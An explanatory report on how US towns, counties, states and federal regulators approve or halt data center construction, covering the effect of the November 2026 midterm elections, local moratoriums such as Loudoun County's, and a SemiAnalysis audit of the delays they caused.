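# Data center regulation in the United States after the November 2026 midterm elections: from towns to states

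## Who decides whether a data center gets built?

A data center is a building or campus full of computers that store data and run software, including artificial intelligence (AI) models. In the United States, local, state and federal governments share authority over whether one gets built. Towns and counties decide what can be built on a piece of land, states issue most of the environmental permits and set the terms of electric service, and the federal government plays a smaller part, mainly through its rules for the interstate grid. Until 2026, most fights over new projects took place in town and county zoning hearings. During 2026, state governments in New York, Texas and Oregon began to halt approvals themselves, and on November 3 voters elected governors who had promised more such halts.

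The usual measure of a data center's size is the electric power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW); 1 GW is 1,000 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest AI campus now running, which Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 MW. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the campus figures from satellite pictures, permits and chip counts, and expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The campus figures exclude cooling and other overhead, which adds roughly 20 to 40%. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so an extra year of permitting is a serious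 delay for a developer.

### Why residents object

In NBC News's November 2026 exit poll, 76% of voters did not want a data center in their community. *Memo to New Governors and Legislators on Effective Data Center Reform* (LeRoy, 2026) cites this figure in arguing for stricter disclosure rules. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) reports that residents complain about electricity bills, water and noise. In rural places, they also have complaints about the land.

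The complaint about bills has the best numbers behind it. PJM Interconnection runs the grid across all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois. Its independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, found that existing and forecast data centers accounted for 9% of PJM's wholesale price of power from January through July 2026, or $10.48 per megawatt-hour (Utility Dive, 2026). That figure covers only the payments that power plants receive for being available, and leaves out any effect on the price of energy itself or on transmission. But data centers did not cause all of the recent rise in those payments (Monitoring Analytics, 2026), and the wholesale price is only part of the monthly bill for ratepayers, the households and businesses that pay a utility for power.

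The figures for water use are much less reliable. The developer of Comanche Circle, a campus proposed for Hood County, Texas, southwest of Fort Worth, asked the local water district for 150,000 gallons a day, about what 500 households use, according to minutes that The Texas Tribune (2026) read. The developer later called that number incorrect and said its three local projects together would need less than 50,000 gallons a day. Outsiders cannot easily check either figure against what existing data centers use, because Texas has no uniform way of tracking the industry's water use, the Tribune found.

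*Zoning & Land Use*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, recommends at least 2,640 feet (half a mile) between a data center and the nearest residential property to limit noise and protect air quality. The extreme case for land use is a 40,000-acre project in Box Elder County, Utah, which county commissioners voted unanimously to advance in the spring of 2026. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* compares the site to Manhattan, but the site is more than twice as large.

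Secrecy makes these problems worse. Developers in Hood County used code names, and an official who presented one project to the county commissioners was under a nondisclosure agreement and could not answer their questions. Six of seven plans that reached the county gave no estimate of power use. Developers promise tax revenue and jobs. The tax revenue can be large for a small county, but most of the jobs end when construction does. One Hood County proposal shows 2,000 workers at the peak and 220 afterwards.

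### One campus and its approvals

Suppose a developer plans a 300 MW campus on farmland at the edge of a town. At full load, it would use more than a third as much electricity as San Diego. The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026), a handout for lawmakers, states that "No single agency approves a data center". The handout is a fair guide to the approval process in other states, though names and thresholds differ. Many of the reviews happen at the same time.

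The first step is usually zoning, the local rules on what can be built where. Towns commonly class data centers as industrial, according to Reed Smith's *Site selection considerations for hyperscale data centers*. If the site's zoning already allows them "by right", local staff only check the plans against existing standards, generally without a public hearing. Farmland normally has to be rezoned, which requires a hearing and then a vote by the elected council or county commission. Opposition from residents has the most influence at this point. If rezoning is refused, the project can't go ahead on that site unless the developer wins in court. Even where the zoning allows a data center, limits on height or noise may rule out the design. The developer then needs building and fire permits, which cover things like fuel tanks and batteries, and a final inspection before anyone can occupy the buildings.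 A refusal at this stage usually means the design has to be revised.

The campus also needs electricity. At 300 MW, it is a large load, meaning a single customer whose demand is big enough to need special rules. The threshold is often between 25 and 75 MW. Connecting the campus to the grid, called interconnection, requires both approval and physical work. The local utility and the regional grid operator study whether lines and substations can carry the extra demand. The state's utility commission, which sets electricity rates and the terms on which utilities serve customers, may have to approve the contract. In Utah, a project that expects to reach 100 MW within five years can choose between the local utility and other suppliers, and how much the commission reviews depends on that choice.

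Town councils are not the only local bodies that can stop a data center. A developer that can't get a grid connection must wait, move, or generate its own power, and the utility that withholds the connection may be a private company. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* records a moratorium on new data center connections to the grid of one Ohio utility, AEP Ohio, that lasted until July 2025. In a dispute in Illinois, the developer PowerHouse Hillwood has accused the utility ComEd of using its monopoly to quash a project, according to Howland (2026), in *Microsoft, PowerHouse Hillwood dispute data center service agreements*. Requesting a connection also doesn't mean a project will be built. By May 2026 the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the Texas grid, had requests from large projects for 439 GW, five times the highest demand it has ever met. About 89%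 of those projects were data centers, and energy experts doubt that developers will build them all.

The federal government becomes involved when data centers connect to high-voltage transmission lines. States have historically regulated the connection of retail customers, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had never asserted jurisdiction over it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*. In October 2025 the Department of Energy asked FERC to do so for customers of 20 MW or more that connect directly to the interstate transmission system. FERC responded with a narrower order on June 18, 2026, which required six regional grid operators (ERCOT is not among them) to justify or rewrite their rules for serving customers of 50 MW or more. White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify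 interconnection rules* says the commission expressly declined to claim new jurisdiction over the connections themselves. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026), states keep control of retail terms, siting, construction, and which companies may sell power to a data center.

The line between federal and state authority is still in dispute. On October 9, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting large loads, partly because its scheme for cutting off those without matching new generation intruded on state jurisdiction (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The major grid operators filed new proposals on November 16. PJM now wants to study large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large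 load interconnection reforms at FERC*). For the imagined campus, the outcome affects how long the grid study takes and who pays for new lines, but not whether the town must rezone the farm.

State agencies issue air permits in most cases. A data center campus will probably need one even if it takes all its electricity from the grid, because data centers keep backup generators. Onsite power, meaning generators (often gas turbines) that a data center runs on its own land, gets a heavier review. In Utah, the Division of Air Quality must approve equipment that would emit five tons a year of any of the main regulated pollutants. The public gets at least 30 days to comment, and air monitoring before construction can add about a year. In Texas, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) issues the permits. Without the permit, construction "can be severely limited", according to ITPro's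 *The biggest hurdles for data center contruction*, although some places let a developer grade the land and pour foundations in the meantime. If a campus on the grid can't get a permit, it could look for cleaner backup equipment, but a campus that relies on its own turbines would have no power.

A data center needs both a water supply and a way to dispose of its waste water. If the campus buys from an existing water utility, that utility decides whether to supply it, and the state usually has no direct say. In Utah, a developer that wants to pump its own groundwater or change the use of an existing water right must apply to a state office, which rules after a 20-day period for protests. The sewer utility decides whether to accept waste water into its sewers, while discharge into a river or the ground may need a separate state permit. A developer that is refused water may be able to find another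 source or use a different cooling system, but the refusal can also lead other public bodies to withdraw their approval. After a water board in Hood County turned down the developer of an 862-acre campus called Fort Spunky, the county commissioners voted 3 to 2 to revoke their earlier approval of its concept plan. The developer sued about three weeks later.

Governments also decide whether to grant tax exemptions. Refusing one doesn't prohibit a data center, but it makes the project more expensive and may send it to another state. According to LeRoy, 37 states exempt data centers from sales tax on building materials, equipment or electricity, and at least four of them (Georgia, Texas, Ohio and Virginia) each lose more than $1 billion a year as a result. State legislatures create these exemptions. Local governments add property tax reductions where state law allows, and such a reduction may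 be the only thing a county without zoning has to bargain with.

### What a town may refuse

A town can refuse a data center only if its state has given it the power to do so. Under the older doctrine, Dillon's Rule, a local government has only the powers the state has granted it, and courts resolve doubts about those powers against it. Under home rule, a later alternative, a state constitution or statute gives a town general authority to govern itself. One version gives the town some protection from the legislature in a defined set of local affairs. In the other, the town may do whatever the legislature has not denied it, but the legislature can later take powers away.

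Whether a town can pass a moratorium, a temporary legal halt on accepting or approving new projects of one kind, depends on its state. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* sorts the states by where this power could come from. Statutes in New Hampshire, Oregon and Minnesota grant it outright. In New York, a 1989 opinion from the state attorney general derives it from the police power, the general authority to protect health, safety and welfare. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the power to adopt zoning does not necessarily include the power to suspend it, so a moratorium that would be routine in Minnesota could be void there. West Virginia has barred local limits on large data centers altogether, an example of preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides the rules of a lower one. The federal Constitution may also require a town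 to compensate landowners if a halt goes too far.

The split between city and county authority is sharpest in Texas, where cities can zone but most counties cannot. Nearly half of the data centers planned in the state would be in unincorporated areas, outside any city, compared with 12% of existing ones. Hill County, in North Texas, nevertheless passed a moratorium of up to a year in May 2026. A developer sued for $100 million, arguing that the county had exceeded its legal authority, and the commissioners withdrew the moratorium two weeks after passing it (Goldenstein, 2026). They adopted a checklist for developers instead. The county's chief official still considered the effort a success because some less serious developers had left.

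Hood County's commissioners twice voted down a moratorium, the first time just after learning that a state senator had asked the attorney general to investigate counties that tried one. In June they approved Comanche Circle without conditions after its developer threatened to sue, according to *Rural Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats* (Arauz Peña, 2026). A district court has since dismissed a suit by developers who said the county had missed its deadlines for deciding on their plans, though Texas Policy Research's *The Hood County Data Center Lawsuit* cautions that the ruling, now on appeal, set no broad precedent on county power. The cost of defending such a suit can influence a small county's decisions as much as the law does.

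### Who can act for the state

Several state offices can affect whether a data center gets built, and their powers differ. The legislature has the broadest powers. It can give towns zoning power or take it away, change the standards for a permit, end a tax exemption, or impose a moratorium by statute. But it is slow, and in many states it meets for only part of the year.

A governor can act within a day, but mostly through existing agencies. The typical tool is a permit freeze, an order to state agencies to stop issuing a given permit, without a new law. A freeze covers only the permits those agencies issue, and it is open to the objection that a statute requires them to decide pending applications. States have paused tax breaks both by law and by a governor's order. According to the law firm Vorys, Arizona's legislature and governor wrote a three-year moratorium on new data center incentives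 into the state budget, while Illinois Governor JB Pritzker directed a department to pause new incentive agreements. Another instruction could end the Illinois pause, but ending Arizona's moratorium early would require another law.

An appointed agency such as the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality has limited discretion because it must judge applications against standards set in statute. It can reject a gas turbine over its emissions, but not because neighbors dislike the data center or fear higher electric bills. The utility commission regulates electric rates. It can raise the price of service to a data center or attach more conditions to it, but it has no say over zoning.

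Foley & Lardner's *Navigating State Legislation for Building and Operating Data Centers* finds no uniform federal regime for building or running data centers. But state agencies issue many permits under federal laws such as the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, and a project on federal land may also need a federal agency's approval.

| Level | Who decides | What they decide | What a refusal does |
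|---|---|---|---|
| Town, city or county | Elected council or commission; planning, building and fire officials | Zoning, site plans, building and occupancy permits, property tax reductions | Blocks the site or forces a redesign; a lost tax reduction only raises the cost |
| Utilities and grid operators (often not government bodies) | Electric utility, regional grid operator, water and sewer utilities | Interconnection, water supply, sewer service | Leaves the campus to wait, find another supplier or build its own supply |
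| State agencies | Air, water and environmental regulators | Air permits, water rights, discharge permits | Stops the generators, wells or discharge in question, and sometimes construction |
| State utility commission | Appointed or elected commissioners | Retail electricity rates, terms of service, some large-load contracts | Sends the contract back for new terms |
| State legislature and governor | Lawmakers by statute; the governor by order to agencies | Tax exemptions, the powers of towns, statewide halts | Raises costs, or closes off a whole class of permits |
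| Federal government | FERC; environmental and land agencies | Transmission rules and rates, national air and water standards, use of federal land | Delays or changes grid service; blocks only projects that need a federal permit or federal land |

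## What did the November 2026 elections decide about data centers?

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress and took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans, according to *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, an Associated Press report published by ABC News (2026). They also gained full control of state government (the governor's office and the legislature) in Wisconsin, Minnesota, Pennsylvania, Michigan and Nevada. Full control makes it easier to write a moratorium into law, which a governor can't do alone. Many of the winners had promised to restrict data centers. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, pledged an "immediate moratorium" until the legislature passes protections for residents, according to Bickerton's *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (2026).

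Very few of these contests were direct votes on data centers. Those that were took place in cities, townships and counties. No state had a data center measure on its statewide ballot.

### The ballot measures

*Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a tracker for the lobbying firm Duane Morris Government Strategies, lists 41 measures in 10 states on November 3. According to unofficial results, voters chose to limit data centers in 40 of them. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. A "yes" vote meant limits in 28 cases and permission or support for data centers in the other 13, so a habit of always voting "yes" or always voting "no" can't explain the result.

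The measures differ a good deal in legal force. Montminy sorts all 50 that localities scheduled for 2026, including six from earlier in the year and three due in December, into four groups:

| Kind of measure | Number in 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Bans and moratoriums | 24 | Prohibits data centers, often above a set size, or pauses permits for 180 days or 12 months |
| Advisory questions | 10 | Tells officials what residents want, without binding them |
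| Votes on specific projects | 9 | Approves or rejects a rezoning, a bond or an agreement for one site |
| Approval and zoning rules | 7 | Sends large projects to a public vote, demands financial guarantees, or adopts zoning |

Many of the bans apply to data centers with peak demand above 25 MW, which allows small data centers but not large AI campuses. The Ohio cities of Conneaut, Defiance, Sunbury and Oregon adopted such bans (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Granville, Piqua and three other Ohio communities banned data centers of any size. One Wisconsin community will now require voter approval for any development that costs more than $450 million. Voters in Nevada refused to allow data centers in the Eldorado Valley Transfer Area.

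The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review requirements for industrial developments, including data centers. That vote did not approve any particular data center.

The result was lopsided, at 40 out of 41, but the places that voted were not representative of the country. Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, counted 38 of the measures in September and found that citizens had put 31 of them on the ballot by petition. Petitions tend to succeed where opponents have already organized. Few people voted on each measure. In *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues (2026) count 265,967 votes across 47 measures, an average of fewer than 5,700 per measure, with 77% of the votes for restriction. Their vote count is best treated as a rough estimate, because their outlet, More Perfect Union, campaigns on the issue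 and their article gives two different totals for how many measures passed.

A ban that voters pass can be harder to undo than one that a council passes. In June 2026, Monterey Park, California, became the first place in the country to ban data centers by public vote, and only another ballot measure can overturn the ban, according to GovTech's *These SoCal Residents Are Nation’s First to Ban Data Centers* (2026). By contrast, the commissioners of Hill County, Texas, withdrew their own moratorium two weeks after passing it.

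Campaigners have tried to get statewide votes on data centers. A proposed amendment to the Ohio constitution would ban data centers above 25 MW, but its backers missed the July 1 deadline to collect 413,487 signatures and are now aiming for November 2027. A Massachusetts proposal, which could reach the ballot in November 2028, would require two-thirds voter approval, plus utility and water certifications, before any data center could receive a local permit.

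### What the winners had promised

The most widely cited count of the winners' positions comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs. It classified 950 Democratic and Republican candidates in 470 congressional races and 74 selected candidates in 36 races for governor by their publicly documented positions. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) applied those classifications to the winners known on November 4, when several races were still undecided.

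| Position before the election | Governors elected | Members of Congress elected |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or moratorium | 12 | 61 |
| Regulation or conditional development | 20 | 246 |
| Known only from a vote for one bill | 0 | 68 |
| Support for development, with no restriction | 0 | 3 |
| No position that could be classified | 2 | 15 |
| Total | 34 | 393 |

By this count, 94% of the elected governors and 78% of the elected members of Congress want regulation or something stricter. The second row of the table is very broad, so these percentages are less dramatic than they sound. It includes candidates who want strict limits on water use as well as those who only want data centers to pay for their own power lines. A politician can support regulation in this sense without opposing the companies, because the industry itself now asks for rules of some kind. Two days after the election, OpenAI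 published a framework that called on lawmakers to write "clear rules for how the industry builds", the AP reported.

The evidence for the position of the 68 members in the third row is thin. They voted for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have required states to consider standards for dividing up the electricity costs of data centers. Senate Democrats blocked the bill, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, called it "toothless", as Edwards reports. Data Center Watch sensibly leaves these members out of its 78% figure, which would be 95% if they were included.

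The first row is more informative, though for members of Congress it combines support for a ban or moratorium at the federal, state or local level. A candidate who backed one town's pause therefore counts the same as one who wants to halt construction nationwide. The parties differ widely in this row. Half of the elected Democratic governors support a ban or moratorium (11 of 22, judging from the published percentages), but only one of the 12 Republicans does, Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire. In Congress, 23% of Democrats and 3% of Republicans do.

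In a separate count, The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry* also found 12 states where the winning or leading candidate for governor had called for a pause. They include Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Michigan, Alaska, Kansas and Maine, as well as New York and Oregon, which had already acted.

A campaign position doesn't show what the winner will do in office. It usually doesn't specify which permits a pause would cover, whether it would apply to projects already under way, or when it would end. Some positions are also recent. David Crowley, the governor-elect of Wisconsin, at first opposed any moratorium, then came out for one under pressure from his Republican opponent. Two days after winning, he told the AP he was considering disclosure of water and energy use, a requirement for community support, and protection for ratepayers. A state could adopt all three without stopping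 construction. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, still expects the winners who promised moratoriums to try to deliver them.

### Did data centers decide any races?

Campaigns acted as if data centers could move votes. They spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, according to the tracking firm AdImpact, and Democrats outspent Republicans on these ads by more than three to one. That would put the Democratic share at roughly $285 million or more. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) gives a much lower figure, $140 million, for Democratic-aligned spending on ads against data centers. One likely reason for the gap is that an ad can mention data centers in passing while attacking an opponent over the cost of living.

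Polls strongly suggest that most people don't want a data center nearby. Besides the 76% in NBC's exit poll, a Gallup survey from the spring found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their community. The Pew Research Center surveyed 10,548 adults between July 20 and August 9, and 60% said they would be uncomfortable with a new data center in their area, according to Gibbs (2026), in *Map shows states welcoming data centers, and those pushing back*. The three polls asked different questions of different groups, so the numbers don't show a trend. In the Pew survey, 68% of Democrats and those leaning Democratic said they would be uncomfortable, as did 54% on the Republican side. Half of all respondents said data centers were mostly bad for household energy costs.

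State polls had similar results. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction. *美 텍사스, 데이터센터 신규 건설에 제동* (박, 2026), a South Korean report on the Texas result, cites a University of Houston poll in which 79% of Texas voters favored limiting the number of data centers.

But people who dislike data centers can still choose candidates based on other issues. The AP cautions that data center regulation "wasn't among the top issues for most voters". Complaints about data centers also overlapped with complaints about the cost of living, which makes their separate effect hard to measure. In some states, both parties had taken a harder line on data centers. Republican candidates in at least five states, including Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, had toughened their language or proposed restrictions before the vote,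 according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). Where both candidates promised limits, voters had less reason to choose between them on this issue.

Newsweek nevertheless concluded that the lawmakers most in favor of accelerating AI were the most likely to lose. Its scorecard rates every sitting member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster), based on votes and public statements. Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost when the article appeared, 13 were boosters. For the Senate, Newsweek reported that two of five defeated Republicans were boosters but gave the share as 60 percent, when two of five is 40 percent.

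The House figure can't support the conclusion, because Newsweek looked only at the losers. Testing whether boosters were more likely to lose also requires the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats, which the article doesn't give. If 85% of all House Republicans were boosters, a national swing that unseated 15 House Republicans at random would remove about 13 boosters, even if data centers influenced no votes. Newsweek's averages make this a serious possibility. On data centers, Republicans in Congress score 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, so in a year when voters turned against Republicans, most of the defeated incumbents would probably have favored data centers anyway.

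The label is also imprecise because the scorecard covers five areas of AI policy, and only one of them is data centers. A high rating may partly reflect a member's views on safety or national security. A better test would compare Republicans in similar districts who had different records on data centers, to see whether the supporters lost more ground than the skeptics. Newsweek didn't do this, and its method doesn't separate the effect of data centers from the national swing.

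Individual races provide better evidence, above all the Senate race in Ohio. By August, Sherrod Brown had spent millions of dollars on ads that tied Jon Husted, the Republican incumbent, to the data center industry. That month, the National Republican Senatorial Committee warned in a memo that data centers, more than anything else in the race, were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". The committee was also pleading for the industry to pay for ads of its own, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes, so it had a reason to exaggerate. But the committee was on Husted's side, and it wrote the memo more than two months before he lost.

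The evidence that data centers decided other races is weaker. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews unseated a Republican senator after running ads about the incumbent's support for data centers. Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat to win the office of Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986, told the AP that his promise to fight data centers had been critical because ranchers everywhere worried about water. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff 2026) makes a similar argument about a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district. Any of these accounts may be right, but Democrats were gaining across the country, and a single victory in such a year can't show how the same candidate would have done without the issue. The evidence is consistent with an effect that was modest overall but large in a few places, most likely Ohio.

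### Towns or states?

The election changed who might regulate data centers next. An expert quoted by The Insider on November 6 said that regulation was now a matter of state policy rather than of individual towns. Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026) had already raised this possibility in April.

The argument for it starts with a governor's powers. Data Center Watch points out that governors oversee state regulatory agencies, permitting and development incentives, while Congress generally has to pass a law before it can affect a project. The Information's *Candidates Backing Data Center Pauses Could Win*, published just before the election, judged that no other office had shown as much power to restrict data centers widely. A developer that loses in one town can try the next, but under a statewide halt it would have to look in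 another state.

About 40% of the data center capacity planned in the United States is in states that want a pause, according to Stock and Thornton (2026) in *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity*. They write that opposition had grown one moratorium or blocked project at a time until the midterms changed its scale almost overnight. Texas alone has about a quarter of the country's planned AI construction, according to a CNN estimate that Bickerton cites. If the two estimates are roughly comparable, Texas accounts for more than half of the 40%. The 40% figure also covers states where politicians want a pause, whether or not one is in force.

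The November 3 results also include evidence against the claim. By early December the new governors had not taken office, but the ballot measures had produced bans, all of them local. More cities moved to ban data centers in the days after the election, according to a Newsweek report linked in Edwards's article. Lauren Bridges, a media scholar at the University of Virginia, told Edwards that data centers were a "multi-level governance challenge" with a role for local, state and federal government. ServerNews' *BMI* (2026) reports that the research firm BMI expects over half of the country's hyperscale projects (the largest kind of data center) to face more political obstacles, but expects no major change of policy and considers a national moratorium unlikely.

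Oregon's experience suggests that towns and counties still matter. The state government had begun to halt data center approvals before the election, yet anger over data centers still helped progressives win control of Washington County, west of Portland. Brannan (2026), in *Fury over data centers drove progressives to flip Washington Co*, found that the winners were drawn into political disputes over data centers before they took their seats.

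## How much have town and county moratoriums stopped?

Towns and counties had adopted more than 300 moratoriums on data centers by the end of October 2026, most of them that year, according to *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026). Its monthly figures, from a survey by Michael Bommarito, show 8 new moratoriums in June 2025 and 173 in June 2026. The number of moratoriums is a poor guide to how much construction they have delayed, though. According to the most detailed audit so far, about a tenth of the capacity planned in places with moratoriums is expected to be delayed.

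The totals also vary by tracker. Interconnected, a newsletter with a public dashboard of local moratoriums, listed 55 active ones in April and 183 in August. Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* counts at least 42 new local bans between June 2 and July 29, far below Bommarito's figure for June alone. Iceotope, which sells cooling equipment, calls its tracker a working list, not a census. Definitions may explain part of the gap, since one tracker may drop expired moratoriums while another keeps them. But the increase during 2026 is too steep for definitions to explain.

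### How a local moratorium works

A moratorium normally starts with an ordinance, a local law that a council or county commission passes by majority vote. Under the ordinance, planning staff stop accepting or approving certain applications until a set date. Pima County, Arizona, narrowly passed a 120-day pause in September (Cree 2026, *Pima County narrowly passes 120-day data center moratorium*), while Palm Beach County, Florida, chose a year and Linn County, Iowa, chose 18 months. Councils can also extend a pause that is about to end, as Baltimore County, Maryland, did in September when it added a year to its own (Bansil 2026, *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County*).

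Each ordinance also defines which projects it covers, sometimes narrowly. Palm Beach County's moratorium applies only to large AI data centers, according to *Palm Beach County commissioners unanimously approve moratorium* (Dorsainvil, 2026). Linn County's applies only to unincorporated land.

Local governments are supposed to use the pause to write permanent rules. Palm Beach County gave its officials the year to research and draft regulations, Pima County is revising its zoning code, and Seattle is studying how data centers affect the city. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a law firm's note to clients, observes that many local governments repeal a moratorium or let it lapse once they have adopted standards for matters such as noise, water use and distance from homes. The firm suggests that those standards may matter more to developers than the pause,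 because they will govern projects after it ends.

Projects that already hold approvals are often exempt from moratoriums. In many states, a developer that has obtained a permit and spent money relying on it may have a "vested right" to finish under the old rules. Chatham County, North Carolina, is defending its moratorium against such a claim. The developer ECO TIP West says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750 MW data center after the county confirmed in a zoning permit that the land's zoning allowed it by right. In Imperial County, California, the developer of what would be the state's largest data center argues instead that an emergency ordinance requires an immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare, and that opposition from residents isn't one. At a hearing on July 28, the court pressed the county to identify the irreparable harm that justified its moratorium.

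Even a short-lived moratorium can be expensive. Hill County, Texas, withdrew its moratorium, but the developer that had sued dropped the case only in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees, WilmerHale reports.

### Loudoun County's pause

Loudoun County, Virginia, west of Washington, has more than 250 data centers, according to States Newsroom's *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes* (2026). Its elected board of supervisors had long approved them. Juli Briskman, the supervisor who proposed a pause, said residents had been "begging us to do something about the unchecked growth of data centers".

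On July 22, 2026, Loudoun County's board voted 6 to 1 to have its staff study a pause on data center applications, according to Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026). The county attorney, Leo Rogers, told the supervisors that moratoriums are illegal in Virginia except in narrow circumstances. Staff were due to present a proposal and a legal analysis on September 15, according to w.media's *Data center capital Loudoun County moves to pause new data center builds* (2026). The board adopted the pause on November 17. Yurrita's *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications* (2026) gives its length as 10 months, but the headline of Cornfield's *Virginia's Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months* (2026) gives 12. Either would run well past the spring of 2027, when the county expects to finish new zoning standards for data centers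 and the substations and backup power that serve them. Work on those standards began in 2025, and Clifton's *Loudoun BOS approves Phase 2 of data center plan* reported an original target of December 2026 for the final vote.

In 2025, Loudoun's board began requiring public hearings for new data centers but exempted 23 that were in development and not yet built. Briskman and another supervisor, Laura TeKrony, wanted to end that exemption. On September 1, 2026, the board postponed the vote on their proposal and asked the county attorney to review it because members feared lawsuits, according to FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects*. A pause on new applications is legally easier than reopening old ones, but it doesn't affect the projects closest to construction.

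The pause covers electrical substations as well as data centers. A large campus can't draw power from the grid without a substation, so the pause could hold up a project whose buildings already have approval. It could also keep data centers running on gas turbines for longer. Vantage runs a data center in Sterling, in the east of the county, on turbines around the clock because the utility, Dominion Energy, had said it could not supply power until 2040. Neighbors have complained for months about the noise and fumes. On November 5, twelve days before adopting the pause, the supervisors voted 6 to 3 to approve a new Dominion substation, after Dominion agreed to connect Vantage in about two years so that it could stop using the turbines. All Virginia News' *Loudoun supervisors approve Dominion Golden Substation 6-3* (2026) reports that the board had no say over the transmission lines that the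 substation will connect to. The State Corporation Commission, Virginia's utility commission, had already approved the overhead lines.

### The SemiAnalysis audit

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, tried to measure what local moratoriums have delayed. It keeps a database of individual sites, built from permits and other filings, and says it reviews each site dozens of times a year. Its analyst Maya Barkin examined each project in areas with local restrictions and estimated which were likely to be late because of those restrictions.

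In September, the firm found about 20 GW of planned capacity in such areas and expected a delay for only 1.5 GW, or 7.5%. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) restates that result. An October update raised the figure to 2.3 GW out of 21 GW, or 11%, in three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The update leaves out the Texas freeze on state permits, which is a state action. The firm expects 38 GW of data centers to come online in 2027.

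The rise from 1.5 to 2.3 GW is large for a single month, but the total covers only three projects, so one more campus could account for it. Both results imply that around nine-tenths of the capacity in places with a moratorium will not be delayed by it. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the audit, moratoriums tend to miss "the site, the permit, or the timeline". Some of this year's pauses could miss the site, and others the permit or the timeline.

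Linn County's freeze covers only unincorporated land, so a developer that finds a parcel inside one of the county's towns can still apply to that town.

Chatham County's moratorium may not stop ECO TIP West's 750 MW project. If the court accepts that the company's zoning permit gives it a vested right, the company won't need the approval that the moratorium blocks, and the project will go ahead under the old rules. A local moratorium also can't block a permit that the state issues, such as an air permit for turbines.

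Pima County's pause shows how a moratorium can fail to delay a project. It ends around late January 2027, so a developer that was still negotiating for land or waiting for a grid study, and did not plan to apply for zoning until February, loses no time. This is probably common, because developers can pursue several approvals at once. Barkin and colleagues write that most of the capacity they examined either already had legal protection or would not need the blocked approval until the pause was over.

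SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells its data center model to subscribers, the articles that report the audit also advertise the model, and the firm has staked its reputation on forecasts of very fast growth. Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel's *Datacenters 2027* (2026) defends the firm's numbers against an investor who expected little more than half as much construction. An audit that found widespread delays would have embarrassed the firm. But its customers pay for accurate dates, and Barkin and colleagues warn that a long freeze in Texas could upset the forecast. Davis and Olson also rely on SemiAnalysis for how fast construction is growing, so their article doesn't independently confirm the audit. Until someone else repeats the audit, 2.3 GW is a reasonable estimate of what local moratoriums alone have delayed among projects that were likely to be built.

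### What the audit leaves out

Because SemiAnalysis leaves low-probability projects out of its timelines, a proposal that residents defeat early may never appear in its figures as a loss. The audit also can't show which projects developers never proposed because they expected a fight. It measures only the effect of moratoriums, and local governments have other ways to stop a data center.

Local governments can also restrict data centers without a moratorium, most directly by refusing the zoning. In July 2026, the supervisors of Prince William County, Loudoun's neighbor, voted 8 to 0 against a land-use plan change that would have cleared the way for a campus of nearly 2,000 acres, where developers had planned 43 million square feet of data centers. According to WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans*, the vote followed a five-hour public hearing,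 and such refusals are rare. In September, the same board ended automatic approvals for data centers, as Lewis reported in *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*.

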